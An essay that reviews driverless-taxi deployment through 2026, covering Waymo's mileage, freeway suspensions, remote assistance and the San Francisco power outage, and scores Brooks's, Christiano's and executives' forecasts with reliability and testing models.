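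In early 2020 Waymo had driven only about 20 million miles, nearly all with a safety driver. It reached one million driverless miles in January 2023 and 100 million about two and a half years later (Asianet Newsable, *Alphabet's robotaxi unit Waymo announces covering 100M driverless miles*). The total was 170.7 million at the end of 2025 (Chowdhry, 2026, *Waymo*), more than 220 million at the end of March 2026 (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*), and over 270 million through June, according to Waymo's latest safety analysis. It passed 300 million in October (Fraga, 2026, *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*).

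These figures suggest about 50 million miles a quarter in the first half of 2026, but the totals don't all cover the same cities. The March total included Atlanta for the first time, so some of the rise since December came from adding that city. The June total covers five areas (Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco), so it may leave out driving in the ten newer ones. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would have passed 300 million in late August, and the real total in October was probably well above that.

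### Freeways, on and off

For its first five years, Waymo did not take paying passengers on freeways, which made long trips across a city slow. On November 12, 2025, it announced freeway rides for some users in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix, the first by a driverless taxi service in the US (Cai 2025, *Waymo Launches First US Freeway Robotaxi Rides in California and Arizona*). It later added freeway rides in Miami and Austin.

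Waymo has since had to stop freeway rides twice. In May 2026 it paused them after its cars drove into construction zones, and in June it filed a federal recall report that described more than a dozen such incidents, according to Potter. It brought the rides back gradually from late July. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down. On November 11 the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo then paused freeway rides in the other states as well.

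Waymo still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, and it continues to offer rides on ordinary streets. The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, and it has set no date for a decision. Construction zones are the kind of irregular situation The Economist worried about in 2019, and Waymo's first fixes did not solve the problem. A driverless service that anyone can use may therefore still exclude freeways, which most human drivers use routinely.

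### Zoox, Tesla and the Chinese companies

Amazon's Zoox carries passengers in a vehicle it designed without a steering wheel. It opened to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 with free rides, and it was charging for them by the time Waymo arrived a year later, 商傳媒 reported. Nevada's regulators have approved up to 8,000 self-driving cars over 12 months for Clark County, which contains Las Vegas. Tesla may run up to 5,000 of them, Waymo up to 1,000, and Uber up to 1,000 through its partnerships with Zoox and Motional. The companies may put far fewer cars on the road.

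Tesla began giving robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, but the service was not driverless because an employee sat in the front passenger seat and could stop the vehicle. In January 2026 Tesla started running a few cars in Austin with no employee on board, mixed in with the supervised fleet. Around San Francisco in 2025, its customers rode with an employee in the driver's seat. Tesla's total number of cities or cars is therefore a poor measure of its driverless service without a count of the cars that carry employees. Even the 5,000 cars that Nevada has approved would be a small fraction of the million that Musk had promised investors for 2020.

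The largest services outside the United States are Chinese. Baidu, the search company, runs a robotaxi service called Apollo Go, whose best-known operation is in Wuhan. Baidu reported 3.1 million fully driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025 and more than 250,000 a week that October, about as many as Waymo was providing each week in April. Baidu's count of 22 cities included some where it was only testing. Pony.ai charges for driverless rides in Beijing, Guangzhou and Shenzhen, and had more than 1,000 robotaxis by the end of 2025.

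Some of the Chinese companies have also taken driverless cars abroad. WeRide, based in Guangzhou, began commercial driverless rides in Abu Dhabi with Uber in November 2025, before any European city had a public driverless service. Pony.ai was still testing outside China at the time.

By the autumn of 2026, Waymo had not opened to the public outside the United States. It has announced plans for London, Munich, Singapore, Madrid and Tokyo, and hopes to carry its first riders in Toronto in 2028. In Germany the work begins with mapping streets and testing with specialists at the wheel, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). In February 2026 Waymo had talked of adding more than 20 cities during the year, including London and Tokyo. By the end of October it had added nine, all in the United States.

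### The money

Waymo is spending heavily to grow, but nobody outside the company knows exactly how much. Its parent, Alphabet, reports its results within Other Bets, a division that also sells internet service and contains several smaller businesses. The division lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). The loss was up more than 40 percent from $1.43 billion a year earlier, while revenue grew by 8 percent.

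A good part of the division's revenue must come from businesses other than Waymo. Half a million rides a week is about 6.5 million a quarter, so if the whole $372 million had come from fares, the average ride would have cost about $57. That is far too much for trips that average around four miles, as Hubbard found they do in California. The loss is also hard to divide, because it includes both the cost of carrying passengers and the cost of building cars and preparing to serve cities that have no passengers yet. The figures therefore don't show whether an established service such as the one in Phoenix makes money.

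Investors are still funding Waymo's expansion. In February 2026, when Waymo had provided 20 million rides, 15 million of them in 2025, they put in $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion. In October Waymo took out its first loan, for $5 billion. The February valuation was higher than the $105 billion to which Morgan Stanley cut its own in 2019, but slightly lower after adjusting for inflation, since prices had risen by about a quarter.

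### What has not happened

Nobody can buy a driverless car. The driver aids that Tesla and other carmakers sell are mostly Level 2, and the few Level 3 features on the market work only in narrow conditions. Musk has still not fulfilled the two-year promise he made in 2015, eleven years ago.

Driverless taxis have not reached most large cities either, although their coverage in the United States has grown. Waymo now serves parts of about half of the country's 20 largest metropolitan areas. It does not offer driverless taxis in New York, Chicago, Washington, Philadelphia or Boston, but it lists all five as places where it is operating or plans to operate. Public driverless services are rare outside the United States and China.

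Most of the missing American cities have hard winters. Of Waymo's 15 areas, only Denver regularly gets heavy snow. Waymo admitted its first public riders there in September 2026, so its first winter of service has just begun. It may well manage, but no company in the United States has yet run a driverless taxi service for the public through a season of heavy snow. In 2020, Leonard and colleagues named hard winters as a reason some places would wait longer than others, and that has held true so far.

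Driverless cars also make up a tiny share of travel. Federal household surveys from 2017 and 2022 imply that Americans make between 5 and 7 billion trips a week by all modes of transport. Waymo's half a million rides a week are about one in 10,000 of those, or slightly fewer. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, and 50 million miles a quarter would give Waymo roughly one mile in 16,000. Many of Waymo's miles are driven without a passenger, including nearly half of those in California in the summer of 2026. If Waymo had reached its target of a million rides a week, it would still have provided fewer than one in 5,000 American trips.

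## How the forecasts score against the record

Several of the pessimists' forecasts can be scored only after deciding whether Waymo's half a million weekly rides count as driverless. Staff in a distant office sometimes help the cars, and one well-known forecaster thinks this help disqualifies the service.

### What the remote staff do

Waymo's remote staff do not watch the cars continuously. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a car sends them a question when it needs help, and they reply with advice that the software can use or reject. The 2021 edition of SAE International's standard, *J3016*, gives the example of a car that meets unannounced roadworks and cannot find a way around. A person in an office gives the car a new path, which it drives by itself.

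In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) describes a probable case of remote guidance. A delivery truck was parked outside his house on a steep San Francisco hill, with a nine-foot load sticking out past its side, when an empty Waymo car came down the hill and tried to squeeze past. Brooks walked straight at the car until it backed up, and it tried twice more. Then it sat still for a while, turned around and drove off up the hill. He inferred that a remote worker had finally told it where to go.

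Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo told Senator Edward Markey its staff have never driven its robotaxis remotely on US roads. Some US staff can move a stopped car forward at 2 miles per hour to clear a lane, but Waymo said they had done so only in training. Tesla gives its staff more control, letting them take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by Markey's office.

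### How often they help

Markey's office asked seven companies how often their staff step in, and all seven refused to answer. California's regulator publishes a count for Waymo. Hubbard reported 161,824 remote assistance stops in the state in the third quarter of 2026, or about 4 for every 100 rides. That is 4.9 per 1,000 miles. The rate per mile was the same in the previous quarter, while empty miles rose sharply, so the need for help seems to grow with miles driven rather than with passengers.

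Brooks had written in January that cars were believed to need help every few miles. The California count covers stops, so it may leave out questions that staff answered while a car kept moving. Waymo's staffing gives a rough check. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any moment for 3,000 cars, which drove more than 4 million miles a week. If every car had asked for help once every four miles, each worker on duty would have had to answer a request every 42 seconds. At California's rate, each would have received fewer than two an hour. Waymo would be unlikely to pay 70 people for so little work unless it kept them in reserve for emergencies, so there were probably more requests than stops. But requests are unlikely to have been as frequent as Brooks thought.

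Through an app called Honk, Waymo also offers gig workers around $20 to go to its cars and do things like close a door that a passenger left open.

### The power cut of December 20, 2025

On that Saturday a substation fire cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Drivers are supposed to treat a dark signal as an all-way stop. Waymo had designed its cars to do this, but also to ask staff for confirmation now and then. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many asked for confirmation at once that staff fell behind, and cars waited in the road for answers. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the outage also knocked out cellular networks, which could leave cars unable to reach staff at all.

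The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) describes what is probably the same figure as nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The figure makes more sense as a count of stoppages than of cars, because Brooks estimated that Waymo had perhaps 1,000 cars on the road, so some must have stopped more than once. Workers had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. According to SFCTA, Waymo's cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

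A small remote staff is enough when cars need help at random times, but a power cut makes all the cars in the area need help at once. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the companies could handle an earthquake. Waymo's remedy was to send the cars information about outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. Brooks saw this as removing a safety check that Waymo should have made unnecessary before it put so many cars on the road. The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars could usually manage without the check, but Waymo did not say how many involved a question to staff.

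### Whether help from a distance disqualifies the cars

Brooks argues that people in 2018 understood a self-driving car to be one that goes where it is told with no further human input. When Cruise later admitted that its staff had been intervening a few percent of the time, Brooks responded, "THIS IS NOT DRIVERLESS", and assumed the same of Waymo until it clearly stated otherwise. He also argues that robotaxis were meant to be cheap because nobody had to pay a driver, and that remote staff put back some of the cost.

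The engineers' standard counts against Brooks. In June 2018, five months after he published his forecasts, SAE International defined a trip as driverless if nobody was on board, or if the people on board were neither driving nor expected to take over. That edition of the standard even allowed a remote human to drive a "truly 'driverless'" vehicle temporarily, for instance after a system failure. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) draws a firmer line between driving and advising, using the example of a car that needs to pass something. The car is Level 3 if a distant human drives it past, and Level 4 if the human sends instructions and the car does the passing.

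That line is not perfectly sharp. *Taxonomy on Remote Human Input Systems* (2021) notes that recognizing objects is part of driving, which the standard assigns to the system, so a remote worker who identifies an object is doing a little of the system's job. The paper still places this kind of help at Levels 4 and 5 because it was unclear where else it belonged.

Koopman argued in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* that remote staff keep the cars moving but do not keep them safe. He said that frequent calls for help might be a problem for a company's costs but not for safety, and he thought the danger was a confused car that did not call. A later incident complicates that view. According to the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out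 after relying on wrong information from a remote worker. Waymo had said that its software could reject bad advice.

It is harder to say what the public of 2018 would have accepted. Markey's office described remote staff as largely unknown to the public before 2026, so most people probably had no opinion about them. The Good Judgment tournament set a looser standard than Waymo needs, since its organizers accepted a service that could have an employee in the car. Brooks's table did not mention remote staff, and he compared the most advanced service to Uber and Lyft.

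Brooks's strict reading, which rules out any service that uses human help, is a poor guide to what most pessimists meant. They said a taxi with no driver in it was far off. The ordinary reading, which SAE International uses, allows remote advice. The strict reading is still useful for judging costs. In mid-2026, Brooks partly gave way in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, agreeing to count "Waymo style services" toward one of his forecasts, though not services with a safety driver in either front seat.

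### Brooks's forecasts of January 1, 2018

Most of the famous pessimistic statements have no dates, but Brooks gave a year for each of his and promised to review them every January until 2050. Most of his are no-earlier-than forecasts, which he marks "NET".

A "no earlier than" (NET) forecast can prove too pessimistic but never too optimistic. "NET 2025" would be wrong if ten cities had driverless taxis in 2024, but right if they got them in 2026, in 2060 or never. A "by 2020" forecast, the kind executives prefer, fails only if the event comes late. When a technology runs behind schedule, nearly every "by" forecast fails and nearly every "no earlier than" forecast succeeds, even if the forecaster had no idea of the true date. The useful check is how close the named year came to the real one.

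The table scores his main lines on driverless cars on both readings.

| Event | Brooks's forecast | What has happened | Strict reading | Ordinary reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | NET 2021 | Waymo opened in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020 | Right | Wrong by under three months, if suburbs count |
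| Such services in 10 major US cities | NET 2025 | Five at the end of 2025, ten in 2026 | Right | Right |
| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | 15 metropolitan areas by November 2026 | Right so far | Very likely right |
| Taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points in a major US city | NET 2032 | Waymo's San Francisco service, 2024 | Right so far | Wrong by about eight years |
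| Service on all streets of Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | NET 2035 | No public service in either | Open | Open |
| A major city bans human drivers from a sizable area | NET 2027, by 2031 | No city has done it | NET right, "by" in doubt | NET right, "by" in doubt |

Brooks's best forecast was the one about 10 cities. Waymo reached its tenth metropolitan area in February 2026, about a year after the earliest date he allowed. He also expected the taxis to be cars that people drove themselves at other times, which has not happened.

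Brooks declared the 50-city forecast correct about 18 months early. He expected Waymo to double from five cities to ten in 2026, and did not think it could then grow fivefold in 2027. Waymo tripled instead, to 15. Another tripling would bring it to 45, still short of 50, so the forecast will probably hold, but by a smaller margin than he expected. Counting individual cities instead of metropolitan areas would shrink the margin further, because several Phoenix suburbs are among the 100 biggest cities.

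Brooks got one forecast badly wrong, the one about arbitrary pick-up points. He expected the first robotaxis to use marked stops, like buses, and thought it would be at least 2032 before they could pick people up anywhere. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this, 8 years earlier than I predicted". He objected to counting it because Waymo uses remote staff and its cars are more selective than human drivers about where they stop. He still complains that Waymo chooses where to collect him and rarely drops him right at his house. That is a shortcoming, but a car that stops near his door is much closer to Uber than to a bus. If Brooks made the same concession here as he did for the 50-city line, this forecast would be wrong.

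Weather also still limits robotaxis, as Brooks expected it would limit the first services. Waymo stopped all service in San Francisco at 4 a.m. on November 23, 2026, ahead of a series of storms, and gave no date for resuming, according to Barmann (2026), in *Monday Morning Headlines*. Its cars had blocked traffic during flooding the week before.

In January 2024, Hiltzik judged in *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* that Brooks's forecasts had held up very well. Waymo was already carrying passengers in Phoenix and San Francisco with nobody at the wheel, but Brooks was still writing that no self-driving cars had been deployed. Much of his good record on driverless cars depended on this strict definition of a deployed self-driving car. Without it, his forecasts did well on how slowly the service would spread but poorly on how soon the cars would drive well.

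### The executives

The optimists did far worse. Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that he collected from major executives around 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, some up to seven years earlier. By his count, none of the 18 had come true, even late.

Brooks chose the list and decided what counted, so the score may be a little harsh. A forecast that some company would run driverless taxis in part of one American city by the end of 2020 would have been right on the ordinary reading. Either no forecast on the list was that modest, or Brooks counted it as wrong on a stricter reading. Most public promises were much larger. In 2015 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have a fully autonomous car in 2018 and that regulators would approve it by 2021, which was wrong on any reading.

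These failures are good evidence that executives' announcements were unreliable, but weaker evidence about what informed people believed, because of the incentive Piper described to publish optimistic dates.

### Christiano's bets

In July 2023, on the forum LessWrong, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a very different account of expert opinion. He had just lost about a dozen bets that self-driving ride-hailing would be available in 10 US cities by that month. He first made the bet in early 2016, at even odds, and repeated it because almost everyone disagreed with him. He put his chance of winning at 60 percent in April 2016, at 50 to 60 percent in mid-2017, and below 50 percent by 2018.

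When the bets came due, nobody could name ten cities that met the standard. Christiano thought Phoenix was the first place that might have met it, in 2022. One reader pointed out that Cruise was operating or preparing to operate in several more cities, and others replied that a service with a waiting list was not available to the public.

According to Christiano, most of the people he talked to in technology thought 50 percent was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars thought it was crazy. He concluded that the supposed wild optimism of those years came mostly from company valuations, vague headlines and Musk. A high valuation does not require much optimism, since a modest chance of an enormous business is worth a lot of money.

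This is one person's memory of arguments with three engineers, too few to show what engineers in general thought. It does fit with the failed promises, though, because executives could promise driverless cars by 2020 in public while engineers doubted it in private. If that happened, part of the change of mood in 2019 and 2020 was the press adopting a view that many engineers already held.

Christiano now thinks he should have said 30 to 40 percent in 2016. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours learning about the field, and he thinks he gave too little weight to experts who knew about obstacles that were hard to put into words. But he thinks 10 percent would have been "about as unreasonable a prediction as 60%". The technology was close enough by 2023 that the date of the tenth city depended on how quickly it improved, on regulators and on a pandemic that set back ride-hailing, any of which could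 have gone differently.

In the comments, Christiano gave a new median forecast of about two and a half years until the public could hail a self-driving car in 10 of the 50 largest US cities, which points to January 2026. Orlando is too small to count. If San José counts separately from San Francisco and an invitation from a waiting list is enough, Waymo reached ten on February 24, 2026. If each metropolitan area counts once and anyone must be able to ride, it reached ten on October 14. Christiano's median was therefore one to nine months too early, which is very good for someone who said he knew nothing beyond the companies' public announcements.

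He also gave a median of three and a half years, or about January 2027, for a harder version in which the service had to be usable for more than half of the commutes in each city. That forecast looks too optimistic. Waymo covers about 50 square miles of the Houston area, and the city alone is about 640.

### Brier scores

Christiano's bets are unusual because he gave probabilities, so they can be given a Brier score. The score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25, and a forecast that is certain and wrong scores 1.

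Driverless cars had not met the ten-city threshold by July 2023, so the outcome was 0. Christiano's 60 percent forecast scores 0.6 squared, or 0.36. The middle of his hindsight range, 35 percent, scores 0.12, and a forecast of 10 percent scores 0.01.

By that measure 10 percent was the best forecast, which seems to contradict Christiano. But one outcome isn't enough to distinguish a good forecaster from a lucky one. Suppose the true chance in 2016 was 35 percent. If those seven years could be repeated many times, a forecast's average score would be p(1 − p) + (f − p)², where p is the true chance and f is the forecast. The first term is 0.23 for every forecast. The second term is the penalty for misjudging the chance, and it is 0.06 for forecasts of both 10 percent and 60 percent, because each is 25 points from 35. If Christiano is right about the true chance, 10 percent was as bad a forecast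 as 60 percent and scored better only because the event didn't happen.

Forecasters are easier to compare when they have answered more questions. Suppose two forecasters in 2016 each gave the probability that driverless cars would operate in 10 cities by 2023, by 2026 and by 2030. The cars had not reached 10 cities by 2023 but had by 2026, which also settles the 2030 question.

| By the end of | Happened? | Optimist's forecast | Optimist's score | Pessimist's forecast | Pessimist's score |
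|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | No | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 2026 | Yes | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.64 |
| 2030 | Yes | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Average | | | 0.14 | | 0.36 |

Through 2023, the pessimist was the better forecaster by a wide margin. Over all three dates, however, the pessimist did worse than someone who always gave a 50 percent chance.

The result depends heavily on the choice of dates. If they had been 2019, 2021 and 2023, a forecaster who always gave lower odds than the optimist would have scored better every time. The rows for 2026 and 2030 are also not independent, because a service that exists in ten cities in 2026 will almost certainly have reached ten by 2030. The optimist therefore gets credit twice for one good judgment.

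The resolution criteria can affect a score more than the forecaster's skill does. The crowd gave Waymo a 15 percent chance of having a driverless service by July 2018, and its forecast scored 0.72 because the organizers ruled that the service had launched. It would have scored 0.02 if they had ruled the other way.

### Verdicts on the four claims

The pessimists' claim A, that the first public driverless service was still years away, was mostly wrong. In late April 2020, industry insiders were talking of a delay of four to six years, and Waymo opened its service to the public about six months later. Their estimate fits the slower companies better. Zoox opened in September 2025 and Tesla ran its first few cars without an employee on board in January 2026, both between five and six years after the estimate. The forecasters who gave ranges did well. Piper had allowed for a limited launch in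 2020, and Urmson's forecast of a handful of cities within 5 to 10 years of 2019 came true near the beginning of that range. Claim A holds only on the strict reading, and few of the people who made it had remote staff in mind.

Claim B, that wide availability was decades away, is holding up, though it is too early to tell whether the wait will last decades. Leonard and colleagues' "at least a decade" runs until 2030, and Waymo provides about one American trip in 10,000. Its weekly rides doubled to half a million in about 19 months. At that pace it would reach 1 percent of trips in about 2037, although growth could speed up or slow down a great deal. An older bet also favors the skeptics. In 2010 the journalist Ryan Avent argued that his infant daughter would never need to learn to drive, because self-driving cars would be ready before she turned 16 in 2026. Tim Lee bet against him and doubted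 that consumers would have them before the 2030s, as National Review reported. Someone without a license can now hail a driverless car in parts of 15 metropolitan areas, but few people would call that wide availability, and nobody can buy one.

The strong form of claim C was that the methods of the day could never produce a car that drives itself. For taxis in chosen areas, this was wrong unless Waymo's improvements since 2020 count as new methods, which is hard to judge from outside the company. Waymo's taxis have driven more than 300 million miles with nobody at the wheel and stop for help about once every 200 miles, so they do most of the driving on their own. The weaker form, that rare situations would be hard and take longer than expected, was right. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that the cars keep meeting situations for which they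 have no script. The power cut, the floods and the freeway closures are examples. Neither form has been settled for a car that can drive anywhere.

The evidence on claim D, that driverless taxis will not be profitable, is mixed. Leonard and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody knew how many cars one remote worker could oversee. According to Waymo's figures for February 2026, it had about 43 cars for each remote worker on duty. Keeping 70 workers on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or less than two minutes for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides, whereas a human driver has to be there for the whole trip. Remote staff are therefore unlikely to make the service lose money, contrary to Brooks's expectation that the rate of human intervention will determine profitability. Waymo still has to pay for cars, cleaning, charging and empty miles, and it does not publish its profit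 or loss.

The New York Times's version of claim D, that the technology could bankrupt all but the richest companies, has proved more accurate. General Motors gave up on Cruise in December 2024. Brooks thinks that only Waymo and Zoox now matter in the United States, and that if both failed, driverless taxis would be shelved for many years however well the technology worked. Their owners, Alphabet and Amazon, can absorb losses for longer than almost anyone else.

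## Why steady improvement can look like a stall

People who thought in 2020 that the first driverless service was still years away made a mistake that outsiders can easily make. A driverless service needs a very low failure rate, and a company can improve steadily for years before reaching it. Meanwhile, the public sees test cars with safety drivers year after year.

### A model with one threshold

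Suppose that a company's software has a serious failure, one that would cause a crash if the safety driver did nothing, once every 1,000 miles. Suppose too that the failure rate halves every *h* years, and that the company will remove the safety drivers when the rate falls to one failure per million miles. That rate is its reliability threshold. After *t* years, the number of failures per mile is

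(1/1,000) × 2^(−t/h)

The company needs a thousandfold improvement. Ten halvings give a factor of 1,024, so the wait is almost exactly ten times *h*, the time it takes for failures to halve. If failures halve every year, the public sees no launch for about ten years, even though the cars are improving throughout.

Suppose a rival improves at the same pace but stops improving at one failure per 100,000 miles. The table uses round numbers for both companies, with *h* set to one year.

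| Year | Steady company: miles per failure | Rival that gets stuck: miles per failure | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Safety drivers in both fleets |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,000 | Safety drivers in both fleets |
| 4 | 16,000 | 16,000 | Safety drivers in both fleets |
| 6 | 64,000 | 64,000 | Safety drivers in both fleets |
| 8 | 256,000 | 100,000 | Safety drivers in both fleets |
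| 10 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | The steady company launches |

At one halving a year, the rival takes 6.6 years to reach one failure per 100,000 miles, where it gets stuck. Until then the two companies' failure rates are identical, so even someone with both companies' data could not tell from the rates which one would get stuck. People who can see only whether the cars carry safety drivers have to wait until year ten to find out. By year five, the steady company has cut its failure rate by 97 percent but is only halfway to its launch.

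Both companies would go five years without a launch, so such a gap is no evidence that the software has stopped improving. It is evidence against very fast improvement, because a company whose failures halved every six months would have launched by then. The missed deadlines of 2018 and 2019 were likewise a good reason to expect driverless cars later than the executives had promised, but not to think that progress had stopped.

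The model may also explain why informed people could disagree so widely about dates. Someone who thinks failures halve every nine months expects a launch after 7.5 years, while someone who thinks they halve every 18 months expects it after 15. A tenfold error in the threshold matters less. If the company turns out to need one failure per 10 million miles instead of one per million, the launch slips by 3.3 years when *h* is one year.

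### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described the same pattern on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025. Around 2014, a friend at what is now Waymo gave him a ride through Palo Alto. The car drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close.

A passenger can learn little about a driverless car's reliability from one flawless trip. A car that has a serious failure every 1,000 miles on average has a 98 percent chance of finishing a 20-mile trip without one. A car a thousand times more reliable would probably look the same to the passenger.

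Karpathy calls the work after the demonstration a "march of nines". A system that works 90 percent of the time has one nine, and one that works 99 percent of the time has two. In his experience, each nine takes about the same amount of work. Each extra nine cuts failures tenfold, which is 3.3 halvings, so the company in the model needs three more nines to launch. If it works at a constant pace and each nine takes the same amount of work, its halving time is constant.

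He guessed that Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there, which would mean that failures halved every six to nine months. When he left, Tesla was still more than three years away from its first robotaxis without an employee on board. By contrast, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher said that the cost of each improvement rose at Starsky Robotics. Both men were describing their own companies from memory, so their accounts don't settle whether each nine is harder to reach than the last.

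### Proving that the cars are safe enough

So far the model has assumed that the company knows its failure rate, but rare failures take a long time to count. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the policy research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles driverless cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do.

In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. If *F* is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *F*)^n. A long enough clean record would be very unlikely for a car as deadly as the average human driver. Setting that chance at 5 percent, which corresponds to 95 percent confidence, gives

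n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 275 million miles

The required 275 million miles is three times the average distance between deaths. A fleet of 100 cars, nearly twice as many as Google had at the time, would take about 12.5 years to cover it, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. This is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. By the same method, one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the 100 cars.

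RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) says that nobody may be able to gauge the cars' safety accurately until a great many of them are on the road. A fleet of 10,000 cars could drive 275 million miles in about 46 days, but a company would have to be confident in its cars before it built that many.

Companies can test for crashes and injuries much sooner than for deaths. Human drivers have 190 reported crashes and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million miles without a crash are enough to test the crash rate, and 3.9 million miles without an injury are enough to test the injury rate. The roughly 20 million miles Waymo had driven before its 2020 launch were therefore enough to learn a good deal about how often its cars would crash, but only about a fourteenth of the distance RAND calculated for deaths.

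Testing can also delay the launch in the model. To show that its failure rate is below one per million miles, the company needs about 3 million miles without a failure. Cars exactly at the threshold have a 5 percent chance of doing so, cars twice as good have a 22 percent chance, and cars ten times as good have a 74 percent chance. A company that tests only 3 million miles may have to wait until its cars are much better than they need to be, which could add one to three years. Driving more test miles and allowing for a few failures would shorten the wait.

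All of these figures assume that the car stays the same during testing, but companies keep changing the software. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that any update can make a car less safe, even if the long-run trend is good. A forecast based on the trend would miss the problem until the next failure. They also warned against treating a falling rate of disengagements as proof of safety, partly because safety drivers pay less attention as the software improves.

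Their own method counts other evidence alongside the miles. For example, a car can have a simple backup system that only brings it to a safe stop. Engineers can check such a system in conventional ways because it need not use machine learning. Strong evidence of this kind reduces the miles a company has to drive, although Zhao and colleagues concluded that some safety targets would remain too high to verify in practice.

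### The slow phase after launch

Most people still have to wait after a launch because, as Leonard and colleagues pointed out, success in one place does not guarantee success in the next. Zhao and colleagues worked out how much a clean record in City A can count toward the proof needed in City B, which depends on how sure the company is that City B is no harder to drive in. A record from Phoenix should therefore count for more in another dry suburb than in Boston in January.

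Growth also exposes failures that a small service would rarely encounter. At the model's threshold of about one serious failure per million miles, Waymo would have had about one in its first million driverless miles, which took more than two years. At its early 2026 pace of 4 million miles a week, it would have about four a week. Regulators and newspapers react to the number of incidents, so a company that wants to keep that number steady must halve its failure rate each time it doubles its fleet.

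If the rate halves every year, a fleet of 100 cars can grow to about 100,000 in ten years, which would still be only about one in 3,000 vehicles on American roads. A decade of steady improvement before the launch can therefore be followed by another decade in which most people never see a driverless car. Waymo's expansion followed roughly this pattern, slow for five years and then much faster.

Costs also slow growth. Karpathy thought Waymo had so few cars because they did not yet pay for themselves after counting the cost of the vehicles, their upkeep and the remote staff. He admitted he did not know the details of Waymo's operation, and he favors the approach of Tesla, his former employer.

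### The long tail

The model treats failures as a single number that keeps falling. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon, has argued since 2018 that the number may stop falling because the remaining failures are all different. A company usually improves its cars by driving until something goes wrong, fixing it and driving on. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he warned that this process might never make the cars acceptably safe, because rare events are too varied. Statisticians call this a heavy or long tail, in which a very large number of events are each very unlikely but together happen often.

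In a NASA workshop talk, *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) gave the example of two cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles and each drive a billion test miles.

- The first car's surprises come in 100 kinds, each of which turns up once every 100 million miles. The company sees each kind about ten times and, with luck, fixes them all.
- The second car's surprises come in 100,000 kinds, each of which turns up once every 100 billion miles. The company sees about 1 percent of them. After it has fixed those, the car meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles, so a billion miles of testing have achieved almost nothing.

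The second car is a worse case than the stuck rival in the model. Its company fixes all of the about one thousand problems it finds, but the failure rate hardly changes.

The example assumes that each fix prevents only one kind of surprise. If each fix also prevented 99 related kinds, the 100,000 kinds would behave like 1,000 families, each of which would turn up about once every billion miles. A billion miles of testing would then expose about 63 percent of the families, and the distance between surprises would rise to 2.7 million miles. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how well the software generalizes from one rare event to others like it.

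In his 2026 article *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman still doubts that driverless technology generalizes well enough. Many rare situations are unusual combinations of ordinary things. For example, a car should stop and then go at a fixed stop sign even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole, but if a road worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Retraining does not always work. Koopman cites a Wired report about a school district that tried, without success, to help Waymo teach its cars to stop for school buses. He thinks that catching enough rare cases is "easily a decade away. If it can be done at all."

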